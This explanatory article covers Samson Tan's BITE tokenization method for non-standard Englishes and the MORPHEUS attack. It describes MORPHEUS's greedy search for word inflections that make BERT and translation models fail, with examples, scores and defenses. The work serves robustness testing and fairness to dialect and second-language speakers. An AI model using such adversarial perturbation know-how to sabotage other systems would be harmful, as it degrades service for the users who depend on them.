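# Base-Inflection Encoding: Samson Tan's Tokenization Method for Non-Standard Englishes

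## Why unexpected word endings trouble language models

Base-Inflection Encoding, or BITE, is a method of preparing English text for a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. It replaces each inflected word with its dictionary form and a symbol for the grammatical ending, so *took* becomes *take* plus a marker for the past tense. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Mind Your Inflections!* because the language models of the time made many more mistakes when words had endings that Standard English does not call for, even where a human reader would hardly pause.

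Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks grammar, such as tense or number, as when *walk* becomes *walked* or *dog* becomes *dogs*. The base form, or lemma, is the form that heads the dictionary entry, so *take* is the base form of *took*, *taking* and *taken*. The use of inflections differs across World Englishes, the varieties of English used around the world, including dialects and the English of people who learned it as a second language. Tan and colleagues quote examples that aren't hard to understand. In a recorded interview, a speaker of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) says "we was moving", where Standard English has "we were moving". A post on a Singaporean computing forum has "I have try it already", which is Colloquial Singapore English (CSE, or Singlish), where the standard form would be "tried".

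In 2020 Samson Tan was an industrial doctoral student, working at both the National University of Singapore (NUS) and the software company Salesforce. In his NUS student profile, *Tan, Min Rong Samson*, he described his research as helping language software understand users whatever variety of a language they speak and however well they speak it. His thesis was titled *Linguistically-Inclusive Natural Language Processing*, according to *Samson Tan*, a page from his research group, Web IR NLP Group @ NUS. He finished in May 2022.

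### How a tokenizer hides the kinship of words

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and gives the model each piece's number instead of its letters. If the vocabulary contained only whole words, the tokenizer couldn't represent any word missing from it. Subword tokenizers therefore keep frequent words whole and break rare ones into fragments that are in the vocabulary.

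The most common tokenization method is byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) explains that BPE starts from single bytes, roughly single characters, and repeatedly merges pieces that often occur together in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. That size is commonly 30,000 to 64,000 pieces for a model of one language and about 200,000 for the multilingual GPT-4o. Two other methods matter for Tan's work. WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's 2018 model BERT, also builds its vocabulary up from small pieces, while the unigram LM method starts with too large a vocabulary and prunes it. All three choose pieces using the statistics of letter strings, without any grammar.

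Irregular verbs show the problem most clearly. *Went*, *took* and *kept* are spelled so differently from *go*, *take* and *keep*, and from one another, that a tokenizer would probably give the six words no pieces in common. The model must learn from context alone that *took* is a form of *take*, and separately that *took* and *went* share a tense. Regular verbs can be almost as difficult. A tokenizer may split *danced* into *dance* and *d* but *dancing* into *danc* and *ing*, which gives one verb two stems. If it also splits *entered* into *enter* and *ed*, the past tense has two endings as well.

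These particular splits are illustrations. When Tan and colleagues ran their examples through BERT's tokenizer and a BPE tokenizer with 30,000 pieces, both kept every word whole. That avoids the odd stems, but *danced* and *dancing* still become two unrelated numbers. Wrong splits do occur with smaller vocabularies. With 20,000 pieces, BPE cut *climbs* into *clim* and *bs*. Spelling variants can also be split. In an example from Wegmann and colleagues, *doing* may be one piece while *doin* becomes *do* and *in*.

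It is less clear how much this difficulty affects models in practice. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) cites the same difficulty with *make*, *made* and *making* as a reason to reduce words to their base forms before training small models. But the main results largely held when the researchers repeated the experiments with ordinary BPE.

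Models do learn much about inflection unaided. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1. In English, the classifiers identified a word's inflection with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at almost every layer. They could also identify the base form in early layers, but they did about as well there when the researchers gave each word form a random label, so that result may be mostly memorization. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied a very small model, Pythia-70m. When they removed the internal features that mark a subject as plural, the model switched to singular verbs.

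A model may still process a familiar word poorly when the word has an ending that rarely appears in that position in the model's training text.

### The MORPHEUS attack

A few months before the BITE paper, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, had tested exactly that. They built MORPHEUS, a program that rewrites the inflections in a sentence so as to make a given model fail. In symbols, it looks for

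$$x' = \arg\max_{x_c} \mathcal{L}(y, f(x_c)),$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the right answer, $x_c$ a version of the sentence with altered inflections, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. The search goes word by word:

1. MORPHEUS labels each word with its part of speech and picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives.
2. For the first of these it finds the base form and generates the other inflections, usually fewer than five. It keeps to the same part of speech, so that the noun *duck* may become *ducks* but never *ducked*.
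3. It tries each candidate in the sentence, runs the model, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. If none does, the word stays as it was.
4. It moves to the next word with the earlier changes in place, and stops once the model's score on the sentence drops to zero. If that never happens, it makes a second pass in reverse order.

This is a greedy search, which chooses a form for each word in turn and may miss the worst combination. But a sentence with ten eligible words and four forms for each has over a million combinations, and one pass tries only about forty. MORPHEUS also needs to see only the model's outputs, not its inner workings.

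The model under attack answered "2018" to the test question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" After MORPHEUS changed three words to make the question "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", the model predicted that the passage held no answer.

That question comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a model must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage or report that the passage doesn't contain one. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For English-to-French translation, Tan and colleagues used BLEU, which compares a model's output with a human translation. Both scores have a maximum of 100. As a control, they also gave every eligible word a random inflection. The table shows some of their reported scores.

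| Model and test | Original text | Random inflections | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions (F1) | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT, a BERT variant, same questions (F1) | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 |
| BERT trained on the older SQuAD 1.1, same questions (F1) | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 |
| Transformer-big, English to French (BLEU) | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |

In question answering, BERT lost 29 percent of its score to the MORPHEUS attack but only 9 percent to random changes in word endings, so most of the damage came from the attack's search for weak spots. But in translation, random endings alone lowered Transformer-big's score by 30 percent. After MORPHEUS changed *struck* to *strikes* and *Fox* to *Foxes* in a news sentence about an Israeli air strike, the model produced unrelated French text about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of Congo. In about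 1.4 percent of cases, it returned the English text instead of translating it.

The gap between the two BERT rows probably comes from the option to give no answer. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer, whereas a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can output "no answer" when the wording is unusual. Tan and colleagues found this troubling because SQuAD 2.0 is closer to real use.

The experiment did not isolate the tokenizer as the cause. MORPHEUS reduced the performance of GloVe-BiDAF, an older reading model that uses fixed word vectors, by 31 percent, far more than the 11 percent drop for BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1. The researchers conjectured that MORPHEUS finds contexts in which a given inflection is rare in the training data. Plural nouns and *-ing* verbs, for instance, were uncommon in the original questions, and their share changed markedly in the successful attacks.

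### Would anyone write such sentences?

An attack that produced gibberish would prove little, so the researchers had people check the altered sentences. They drew 130 from each of the two datasets, choosing only from those that had badly hurt a model's performance, and showed each to three paid online workers. The workers judged whether the sentence could have been written by a native speaker, a second-language speaker, a beginner, or no human, and how likely it was to mean the same as the original.

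Workers recruited without regard to background judged about 95 percent of the sentences to be plausibly human, most often written by a second-language speaker, and about 92 percent at least somewhat likely to keep their meaning. Native speakers of US English judged 14 percent of the altered questions non-human, compared with 6 percent for the general pool. They put 16 percent on the "unlikely" side of the meaning scale, compared with 7 percent, but also chose "highly likely" more often, 53 percent to 34, so they were more divided about meaning. Nearly half of the implausible sentences had *am* or *been* in place of *is* or *are*.

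These ratings support the claim that most of the altered sentences are readable and could come from a person. They are weaker evidence that people do write this way. Tan and colleagues deliberately mentioned second-language speakers in the questionnaire so that workers would consider the possibility, and they showed the original sentence beside the altered one.

### From brittle models to discrimination

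Tan was interested in these failures because of whom they would affect. According to figures Tan and colleagues cite, two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language, and many native speakers use a dialect such as AAVE. Both groups often vary in the inflections they use, but developers train and test their models mostly on error-free Standard English. If unexpected inflections make a model fail, the failures will affect these speakers more, even if nobody intended it. Human listeners routinely ignore or mentally correct such inflections, and the BITE paper holds software to the same standard.

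*It's Morphin' Time!*, Salesforce's blog post on the study, warns that users might give up on a system that keeps failing to understand them, or lose access to an essential service if the system is the way into a government portal. It argues that linguistic discrimination is often a form of racism and deserves the same urgency, since linguistic minorities are often ethnic minorities too. It also cites the arrest of a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". His post was in Arabic, so the case shows that mistranslation can cause harm but has no bearing on English inflection.

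Tests on altered sentences are weak evidence of how models handle actual speakers. MORPHEUS picks whichever endings hurt a particular model most, and no speaker chooses endings that way. Tan and colleagues admit that the attack finds a model's weak spots, not the distribution of real learners' errors. The random control doesn't represent real speakers either, because it draws a new ending for every noun, verb and adjective, which is probably more than most writers would alter.

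More recent studies suggest that the disadvantage is real but that inflection accounts for a small part of it. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to rewrite exam-style questions using the grammatical rules of several dialects, then tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on them. Leaving off plural endings, as CSE allows, lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 0.3 percentage points, and replacing *there* with *it*, as in "is it a difference between", lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models English translations of Chinese users' requests at different levels of fluency. Less fluent prompts led to worse answers, but grammar mattered less than content or mechanics such as spelling and punctuation.

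Testing one feature at a time misses the combined effect of several. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports larger losses when second-language phrasing and typing errors occur together than when either occurs alone. MORPHEUS changes only inflections, but few learners write without other mistakes.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues first tried to fix the problem with more training. Running MORPHEUS over a whole training set would have taken far too long, so they collected the altered test sentences that had lowered a model's score and counted how often each kind of inflection appeared in them. They then drew a new inflection at random for each noun, verb and adjective in the training set, favoring the kinds they had counted most often. They made four altered copies of every example, added them to the originals, and trained the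 already trained model for one more pass, or epoch, over the enlarged set.

After retraining, SpanBERT's score on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions rose from 69.47 to 85.17 against the original attacks, and it still scored 82.76 against new MORPHEUS attacks on the retrained model. Its score on unaltered questions fell from 88.52 to 86.80. Transformer-big recovered less, from 20.57 to 31.79 BLEU, and lost more than three points on clean text. Both the question-answering and translation results have a small built-in advantage, because the researchers took the inflection counts from the same test material they then used to measure the improvement.

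Reviewers suggested a different defense, placing a grammar corrector in front of the model. Tan and colleagues agreed that this would probably help, but objected that it would double the computation for every request, and that institutions short of money might then leave minority users without the corrector. Adversarial fine-tuning adds no computation after training.

This fix has to be repeated for every dataset used to train a model. The researchers compared it to treating a symptom and leaving the cause, and proposed looking "further upstream" for a solution. They next looked at the tokenizer, which all text passes through before it reaches the model.

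## How the encoding works and how tokenization researchers judged it

BITE works in front of the subword tokenizer and does not replace it. Tan and colleagues process each sentence as follows:

1. A simple program splits the sentence into words and punctuation marks.
2. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word with its grammatical category. Tan and colleagues used the tagger in NLTK, a free Python toolkit for processing language.
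3. If a word is an inflected noun, verb or adjective, a second program, lemminflect, finds its base form using a dictionary and a set of rules. BITE writes the base form in place of the word and puts the tagger's label after it as a separate symbol.
4. All other words stay as they are, including nouns, verbs and adjectives already in their base form.
5. An ordinary subword tokenizer, such as WordPiece or BPE, processes the result.

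The labels come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists annotated with grammatical information. VBD stands for a past tense, VBN for a past participle such as *taken*, VBG for an *-ing* form and NNS for a plural noun. In an example from the first version of the paper, Tan and colleagues encode "Jack jumped the hurdles" as

[Jack, jump, VBD, the, hurdle, NNS].

*Jumped*, *danced* and *took* all get the same tag, VBD, so the model has to learn only one past-tense marker, however the word is spelled. The tag also helps lemminflect find the right base form, since *saw* comes from *see* when it is a verb but not when it is a noun.

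The Singaporean forum post "I have try it already" shows what the method does with an unexpected form. If the tagger recognizes *try* as a verb without an ending, the two versions of the sentence come out like this:

| Sentence | Encoding |
|---|---|
| I have tried it already | [I, have, try, VBN, it, already] |
| I have try it already | [I, have, try, it, already] |

With BITE, the verb is identical in both sentences, and the only difference is the missing VBN symbol. The model can still detect the unusual grammar from its absence, and it did better on some altered text when the researchers replaced every inflection symbol with the same dummy symbol.

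Some non-standard phrases get the same encoding as their standard equivalents. The Penn Treebank has a single past-tense label for all persons and numbers, so *was* and *were* both become *be* plus VBD. The AAVE phrase "we was moving" and the standard "we were moving" are therefore both encoded as [we, be, VBD, move, VBG].

To add BITE to BERT, which already had a fixed vocabulary, Tan and colleagues put the inflection symbols into unused vocabulary slots and kept every other entry. BERT had not been trained on these symbols, so it needed some further training before it could use them.

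### Recovering the original sentence

In the first version of the paper, from April 2020, Tan and colleagues called the encoding "informationally lossless", meaning that a program could always rebuild the original sentence from it. In the final version, they say only that this is usually possible. They name one exception, overabundance, which is the linguists' term for a word with two forms in the same grammatical role. For instance, *dreamed* and *dreamt* are both encoded as *dream* plus VBD, which doesn't record which one the writer chose.

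*Was* and *were* raise a similar difficulty, because a program that decodes "we be VBD" has to choose between them and would probably choose the standard *were*. This does no harm in a system that only reads English, but one that writes it might change a dialect speaker's "we was" to "we were".

Tan and colleagues count generation among the benefits of BITE. A model could produce a base form and an inflection symbol and leave the spelling to lemminflect. None of their experiments tested this. BERT classified sentences or marked the answer in a passage, and the translation model took English input and produced German.

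### Tagging errors and longer sequences

The NLTK tagger labels 97.2 percent of words correctly on a standard test of *Wall Street Journal* text, but BITE is meant for sentences unlike those in the *Journal*. In one test sentence containing "it could turns out even better", the tagger labeled *turns* as a singular noun, probably because a verb ending in *-s* almost never follows *could* in edited English. BITE then treated *turns* as a base form and left it unchanged, although the method was built to handle this kind of ending.

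Misspellings also cause tagging errors. Tan and colleagues suggest using a tagger that tolerates them, or training one on dialect text, though they note that dialect data is often scarce or doesn't exist. Adapting BITE to another language would also require a tagger for that language, and many languages lack the labeled text to train one.

BITE's other drawback is that it lengthens text. About 17.89 percent of the words in an average sequence are inflected, and each adds a symbol, so BITE should make text about 18 percent longer. When the researchers trained subword tokenizers on text that BITE had already processed, the increase generally stayed below 13 percent, because these tokenizers had fewer word forms to fit into their vocabularies and could keep more base forms whole. The relative increase was greater for large vocabularies, since an ordinary tokenizer with a large vocabulary stores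 more inflected forms as single pieces.

BERT and most later language models are Transformers, a type of network that compares every position in a text with every other. A 13 percent increase in text length is modest, but it makes that comparison take up to 28 percent more work. Tan and colleagues point out that BITE can never double the length of an English text, because it adds at most one symbol per word. They expect much longer sequences in languages with richer inflection.

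### Two measures of vocabulary efficiency

Tan and colleagues also argued that BITE makes better use of a limited vocabulary. A regular verb has four written forms, such as *walk*, *walks*, *walked* and *walking*, so a hundred regular verbs have four hundred. BITE can represent them all with a hundred base forms and four symbols (*walked* needs two, because it can be a past tense or a participle), and it uses the same four symbols for every other verb.

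Tan and colleagues first measured coverage, the share of the words and punctuation marks in a large text that a vocabulary contains. They took a million examples from Wikipedia and a collection of online books, and filled one vocabulary with the most frequent words and another with BITE's most frequent base forms and symbols. BITE's coverage was higher, by 5 to 7 percent for vocabularies of fewer than 10,000 entries and by less for larger ones. They themselves call the plain list of whole words a trivial baseline. A subword tokenizer splits words missing from its vocabulary rather than losing them, so higher coverage only reduces the number of splits.

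The second measure, symbol complexity, applies to subword tokenizers. It is the total number of symbols a tokenizer needs to write each word in a list once, with an extra penalty for anything it can't represent:

$$\text{SymbComp}(S_1, \ldots, S_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( |S_i| + u_i \right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of different words, $|S_i|$ is the number of symbols in the encoding of word $i$, and $u_i$ is the number of those symbols that are "unknown". An unknown symbol therefore counts twice. Suppose a tokenizer keeps *dance* whole, splits *tumble* into *t* and *umble*, and outputs one unknown symbol for *café* because it has no piece containing *é*. The three words score 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5. Lower totals are better, and a tokenizer that also kept *tumble* whole would score 4.

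WordPiece, BPE and unigram LM all had lower symbol complexity when Tan and colleagues trained them together with BITE. But they measured this on the 83,118 single-word entries in WordNet, an electronic dictionary whose entries are base forms. BITE therefore got the full benefit of the vocabulary space it had freed without having to add any inflection symbols. If the list had included *tumbled*, a tokenizer with that word in its vocabulary would have needed one symbol for it, and BITE at least two.

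Symbol complexity also gives a rare word the same weight as a common one. BITE produced longer sequences than the ordinary tokenizers in running text, where inflected words are frequent. The symbol complexity results therefore show that BITE leaves room for more base forms, but not that it is more efficient overall.

The individual examples are more persuasive. With a vocabulary of 20,000 entries, BPE split *dreaming* into *dre* and *aming*, and *tumbled* into *t* and *umbled*. WordPiece split *tumbled* into *tum* and *bled*. After training with BITE, both tokenizers had *dream* and *tumble* as whole entries. Unigram LM split these words sensibly even without BITE.

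### The BigScience survey and BLOOM

EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2020. In 2021, Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues discussed BITE in *Between words and characters*, a history of tokenization written for BigScience, an open collaboration of several hundred researchers. They listed it as a successful use of base forms and grammatical labels to handle large, noisy vocabularies. They also saw an advantage over methods that only split words, because encoding *ate* as *eat* plus a tense label shows that the two words are related, which splitting *ate* cannot do.

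In the same passage, they noted that people often consider this kind of analysis "slow and needlessly complicated". The praise is not independent, since Tan co-wrote the survey and was one of the two chairs of the working group behind it.

Across the studies they surveyed, Mielke and colleagues found no conclusive winner between tokenizers based on word structure and purely statistical ones. Two studies that used hand-built or hand-checked analyses reported gains in language modeling for languages like Turkish and in translation of Turkish and Uyghur. Programs that discover word parts automatically mostly failed to beat BPE in translation. BITE is closer to the studies with better results because it relies on a dictionary and a trained tagger, but those studies concerned languages with far more inflection than English.

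BigScience then built BLOOM, its own language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Although Tan was among the model's many authors, the team chose a byte-level BPE tokenizer with 250,680 entries. Because it starts from bytes, this tokenizer never needs an unknown symbol (*BLOOM*, 2022).

The BLOOM team's priorities were almost the reverse of those behind BITE. They wanted to lose no information, and they didn't alter the text before tokenizing it, to keep the model as general as possible. They rejected even a standard clean-up of characters, which would have turned 2² into 22, and avoided rules specific to English, such as splitting off the *n't* in *don't*. BLOOM's training data covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BITE would have needed a tagger for each human language and would not have helped with code.

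BITE's code doesn't seem to have many users. As of April 2024, its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 11 stars and 3 copies made by other developers under the title *Base-Inflection Encoding*. These counts are a rough sign of use at best, because researchers can reimplement a short algorithm without using the original code.

### Later evidence on tokenizers that follow word structure

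The largest comparison across languages, *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025), found almost no benefit from respecting word structure. It checked whether tokenizers cut words where a linguist would, as in *book* plus *s*. The score consists of recall, the share of correct boundaries that the tokenizer finds, and precision, the share of its cuts that are correct. A tokenizer that splits *books* into *boo*, *k* and *s* has full recall because it finds the one correct boundary, but a precision of one half because it also makes a wrong cut.

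They compared these scores with existing models' results on seven tasks. Agreement with word structure explained at most 2.4 percent of the variation in performance, and the relationship was slightly negative. Of the five tokenizers they examined, BLOOM's had the lowest recall and precision.

This is stronger evidence against the general idea behind BITE than against BITE itself. Arnett and colleagues excluded irregular words because their score only works for words that divide neatly into a stem and an ending. Their data therefore leave out pairs like *took* and *take*, where BITE has the clearest advantage. The models also differed in many ways besides their tokenizers.

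Experiments that train similar models with different tokenizers are better suited to the question, and their results are mixed. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, published in 2025, includes a comparison of plain BPE with BPE applied after Morfessor, a program that discovers word parts from statistics. Two of the English tests were finding names in text (scored by F1) and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (scored by accuracy). *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) reports these scores:

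| Vocabulary size | Names, BPE | Names, Morfessor + BPE | Sentiment, BPE | Sentiment, Morfessor + BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 63.37 | 63.06 | 72.86 | 72.10 |
| 16,384 | 68.78 | 68.05 | 72.02 | 71.75 |
| 50,277 | 67.38 | 70.21 | 71.86 | 74.01 |

Plain BPE did slightly better with the two smaller vocabularies. Morfessor led by two to three points with the largest vocabulary, which is the closest to the sizes in common use. However, Morfessor only splits words, so it can't link *took* to *take* either.

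Results are more favorable in Arabic, which has much richer word structure than English. The developers of the Arabic language model Fanar built a version of BPE that takes word structure into account. *Fanar* (2025) reports that models trained with it learned faster and reached a lower training loss than models with plain BPE.

Such comparisons can mislead because developers usually average the loss over tokens, the pieces a tokenizer produces. If two models each need 100 bits to predict the same sentence, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the first averages 5 bits per token and the second averages 4, although they predict the sentence equally well. A tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces can therefore lower the loss without improving prediction, which may partly explain Fanar's result.

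The other problem is extra training. In experiments on Nepali, *Preserving Morphemes* (2026) found that a tokenizer designed to keep word parts intact produced more tokens from the same text, so its model took 16.3 percent more training steps in each pass through the data. The researchers trained a plain BPE model for the same number of steps to make the comparison fair. BITE also lengthens text, so comparisons between it and plain BPE need the same caution.

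A newer method also separates base forms from endings, but does so inside the model. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, start from the finding that language models represent the change from *walk* to *walked* as a roughly constant shift in the list of numbers that stands for the word. They add that shift to the representation of *walk* to get *walked*. The result is a single representation, so the method doesn't need the extra symbol that BITE adds to the text. Reif and colleagues cut vocabularies by up to 10 percent without changing the models' weights or losing performance on tasks, which is further evidence that models learn much about inflection unaided.

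### Whether vocabulary measures predict performance

Symbol complexity is one of many scores that researchers compute from a tokenizer alone, hoping to choose a good tokenizer without the expense of training a model. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested 29 such scores on 159 models in nine languages in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*. Nineteen had a statistically significant relationship with performance, but the strongest correlation was only 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Almost every score correlated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others, and combining two scores barely improved the predictions.

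The choice of tokenizer still mattered. Across 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, average performance varied by 4.5 percentage points, and on one test the gap between best and worst was 46 points. Lopardo and colleagues worked with fairly small models, so these effects may differ in size in the largest ones. But their results give little reason to expect that BITE's lower symbol complexity alone would produce a better model.

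*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When the researchers compared tokenizers within one language, eight of nine scores were related to how well the trained model predicted text, closely enough to rule out poor tokenizers before training. But the scores associated with better performance on tasks varied greatly between languages.

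They measured prediction in bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. This avoids the averaging problem described above, and many researchers have treated it as neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it isn't. An untrained model that considers every entry in a vocabulary of size $V$ equally likely scores

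$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2 V,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $B$ the number of bytes. A larger vocabulary reduces $N$ but increases $\log_2 V$, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text the best score comes at a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries, even though none of the models has learned anything.

In trained models, bits per byte was only weakly related to useful ability. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, each trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer, and compared bits per byte with scores on four tests. If lower bits per byte reliably meant a better model, all four correlations would be close to −1. The strongest was −0.30, for school mathematics, and the correlation for judging grammar was 0.02.

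## Tests on altered sentences and on translation

Tan and colleagues also trained models with BITE and then tried to make them fail. For each task, they fine-tuned two copies of BERT-base, the smaller of Google's two original BERT sizes, with the same default training settings. One copy used only BERT's own WordPiece tokenizer, and the other applied BITE before WordPiece.

The first task was SQuAD 2.0, the reading test from the MORPHEUS experiments. The second was MultiNLI, in which a model classifies the first of two sentences as implying the second, contradicting it, or neither. For instance, "The dog is asleep on the sofa" implies "An animal is resting". MultiNLI has an in-domain test set, which comes from the same kinds of writing as the training examples, and an out-of-domain test set, which comes from other kinds.

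The researchers then ran MORPHEUS against each model separately. It searches for the word endings that most reduce a given model's performance. Attacking each model separately makes the test harder for BITE, because altered sentences that cause errors in one model often cause fewer in another. In the earlier MORPHEUS study, Tan and colleagues found that attacks aimed at BERT lowered its score on all SQuAD 2.0 questions from 81.52 to 67.24, but sentences found by attacking SpanBERT lowered BERT's score only to 75.54.

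| Test | Text | WordPiece | BITE | BITE, extra epoch | WordPiece, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions (F1) | Original | 74.58 | 74.50 | 75.46 | 79.07 |
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions (F1) | Attacked | 61.37 | 71.33 | 72.56 | 72.21 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions (F1) | Original | 72.75 | 72.71 | 73.69 | 74.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions (F1) | Attacked | 59.32 | 69.23 | 70.66 | 68.23 |
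| MultiNLI, in-domain (% correct) | Original | 83.44 | 83.01 | 82.21 | 83.86 |
| MultiNLI, in-domain (% correct) | Attacked | 58.70 | 76.11 | 81.05 | 83.87 |
| MultiNLI, out-of-domain (% correct) | Original | 83.59 | 83.50 | 83.36 | 83.86 |
| MultiNLI, out-of-domain (% correct) | Attacked | 59.75 | 76.64 | 81.04 | 75.77 |

On original text, BITE lowered scores by less than half a point on every test. On text altered by the attack, it raised scores by about 10 points on SQuAD and 17 on MultiNLI. Plain BERT lost almost 25 points of in-domain MultiNLI accuracy to the attack, while BERT with BITE lost about 7.

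These gains are surprisingly large given how little BITE increases the overlap between an original sentence and its altered version. In a separate test without a model, Tan and colleagues found that the two versions were only 1 to 2.5 percent more similar after BITE encoding than after ordinary tokenization. If MORPHEUS changes *jumped* to *jumps*, one symbol changes under either method. WordPiece replaces the symbol for the whole word, whereas BITE keeps *jump* and changes only VBD to VBZ, the label for a present-tense verb ending in *-s*. The benefit therefore probably comes from keeping the symbol that carries the word's meaning.

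The researchers reported one number for each condition, without repeated runs or error bars. Random variation between training runs could easily explain a difference of half a point, but probably not a gain of 17 points.

### Comparison with adversarial fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues also compared BITE with their earlier remedy, adversarial fine-tuning, which they applied to the WordPiece model. Adversarial fine-tuning adds an epoch of training on altered sentences, so they gave the BITE model an extra epoch on unaltered examples only.

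BITE scored higher than adversarial fine-tuning on three of the four attacked tests. Its lead was negligible on answerable SQuAD questions, but on out-of-domain MultiNLI it scored 81.04 against 75.77. Adversarial fine-tuning scored higher on attacked in-domain MultiNLI, by 83.87 to 81.05, and on the original text in all four tests. Its largest lead there was 3.6 points, on answerable SQuAD questions.

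The researchers attributed adversarial fine-tuning's better scores on original text to the amount of training. With four altered copies of each example, one epoch covers five times as many examples as an epoch on the original data. BITE therefore needed much less computation, and even without its extra epoch it was already ahead on two of the attacked tests. The researchers also suggested that adversarial fine-tuning works less well when the attacked text is a different kind of text from the training data. BITE applies the same procedure to any text, and its attacked scores on the two MultiNLI sets were almost identical.

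However, the comparison between the two MultiNLI sets depends on a doubtful number. The adversarially fine-tuned model reportedly scored 83.87 on attacked in-domain sentences and 83.86 on the original ones. MORPHEUS keeps a change only if it increases the model's loss, so it should almost never turn a wrong answer into a right one. It would also be strange for the attack to do no damage on one test set but lower the same model's score by eight points on the other. The figures are the same in the first and final versions of the paper. If 83.87 is a misprint, BITE may not have lost the in-domain comparison, and adversarial fine-tuning may not be much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of text.

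The extra epoch raised BITE's attacked score on in-domain MultiNLI from 76.11 to 81.05, although the model saw no altered sentences during that epoch. The researchers didn't report results for a WordPiece model with an extra epoch on original text, so it is unclear whether the improvement depended on BITE or would have come from longer training with either tokenizer.

### Translation from English to German

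Tan and colleagues trained Transformer-big models to translate English into German, with and without BITE. They also trained a version in which a single dummy symbol replaced all of BITE's inflection symbols.

| Encoding of the English text | BLEU, original | BLEU, attacked | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subwords | 29.13 | 14.71 | 50% |
| BITE | 29.61 | 17.77 | 40% |
| BITE with one dummy symbol | 28.14 | 20.91 | 26% |

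BITE slightly improved translation of the original text, and the model finished learning after 20,000 updates to its weights instead of 28,000. BITE protected the model against the attack much less than it had protected BERT. The model still lost 40 percent of its score, and BITE prevented less than a fifth of the loss.

BLEU may overstate the remaining damage. If MORPHEUS changes *struck* to *strikes*, a model that correctly translates the verb into the German present tense gets a lower score, because the human translation is still in the past tense. This is less of a problem in question answering, where the right answer usually stays the same when a verb in the question changes tense.

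More recent translation models handle isolated errors better. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on European Parliament speeches, with at most one error added to each sentence. The researchers scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that agrees with human judgments more closely than BLEU does. In translation from English to Spanish, changing a noun from singular to plural or the reverse lowered the score of one model, OPUS-MT, from 78.72 to 77.74. After the researchers trained its encoder, the part that processes the English text, on sentences with such errors, the gap shrank to 0.17 points. The model then scored 78.99 on clean text, almost the same as a model trained on clean sentences, which scored 78.97.

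Issam and colleagues also examined how the encoders handle a wrong word. Simple classifiers trained on the encoder's internal activity became better at detecting the error over roughly the first half of the layers. Overall, the wrong word's representation moved closer to the correct word's across the layers. The encoder thus does part of what BITE does to the text before it reaches the model. These results don't show that the newer models would withstand a full MORPHEUS attack equally well, since one random error is much milder than endings chosen to do the most damage.

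### One dummy symbol for all inflections

The dummy-symbol test is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to find out what that part contributes. It replaces every inflection symbol with the same dummy symbol, so "she walks" and "she walked" both become [she, walk, dummy]. The model still receives a signal that a word is inflected, but not which inflection it has.

Using the dummy symbol made the models more robust. BERT's score on attacked MultiNLI rose from 76.11 with full BITE to 80.17, and the attacked translation score rose from 17.77 to 20.91. But translation of the original text was worse than with ordinary subwords. Translating into German requires choosing between *geht* ("walks") and *ging* ("walked"), and the dummy symbol doesn't record tense. This loss probably affects MultiNLI less because many of its sentence pairs can be judged without knowing the exact tense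 or number.

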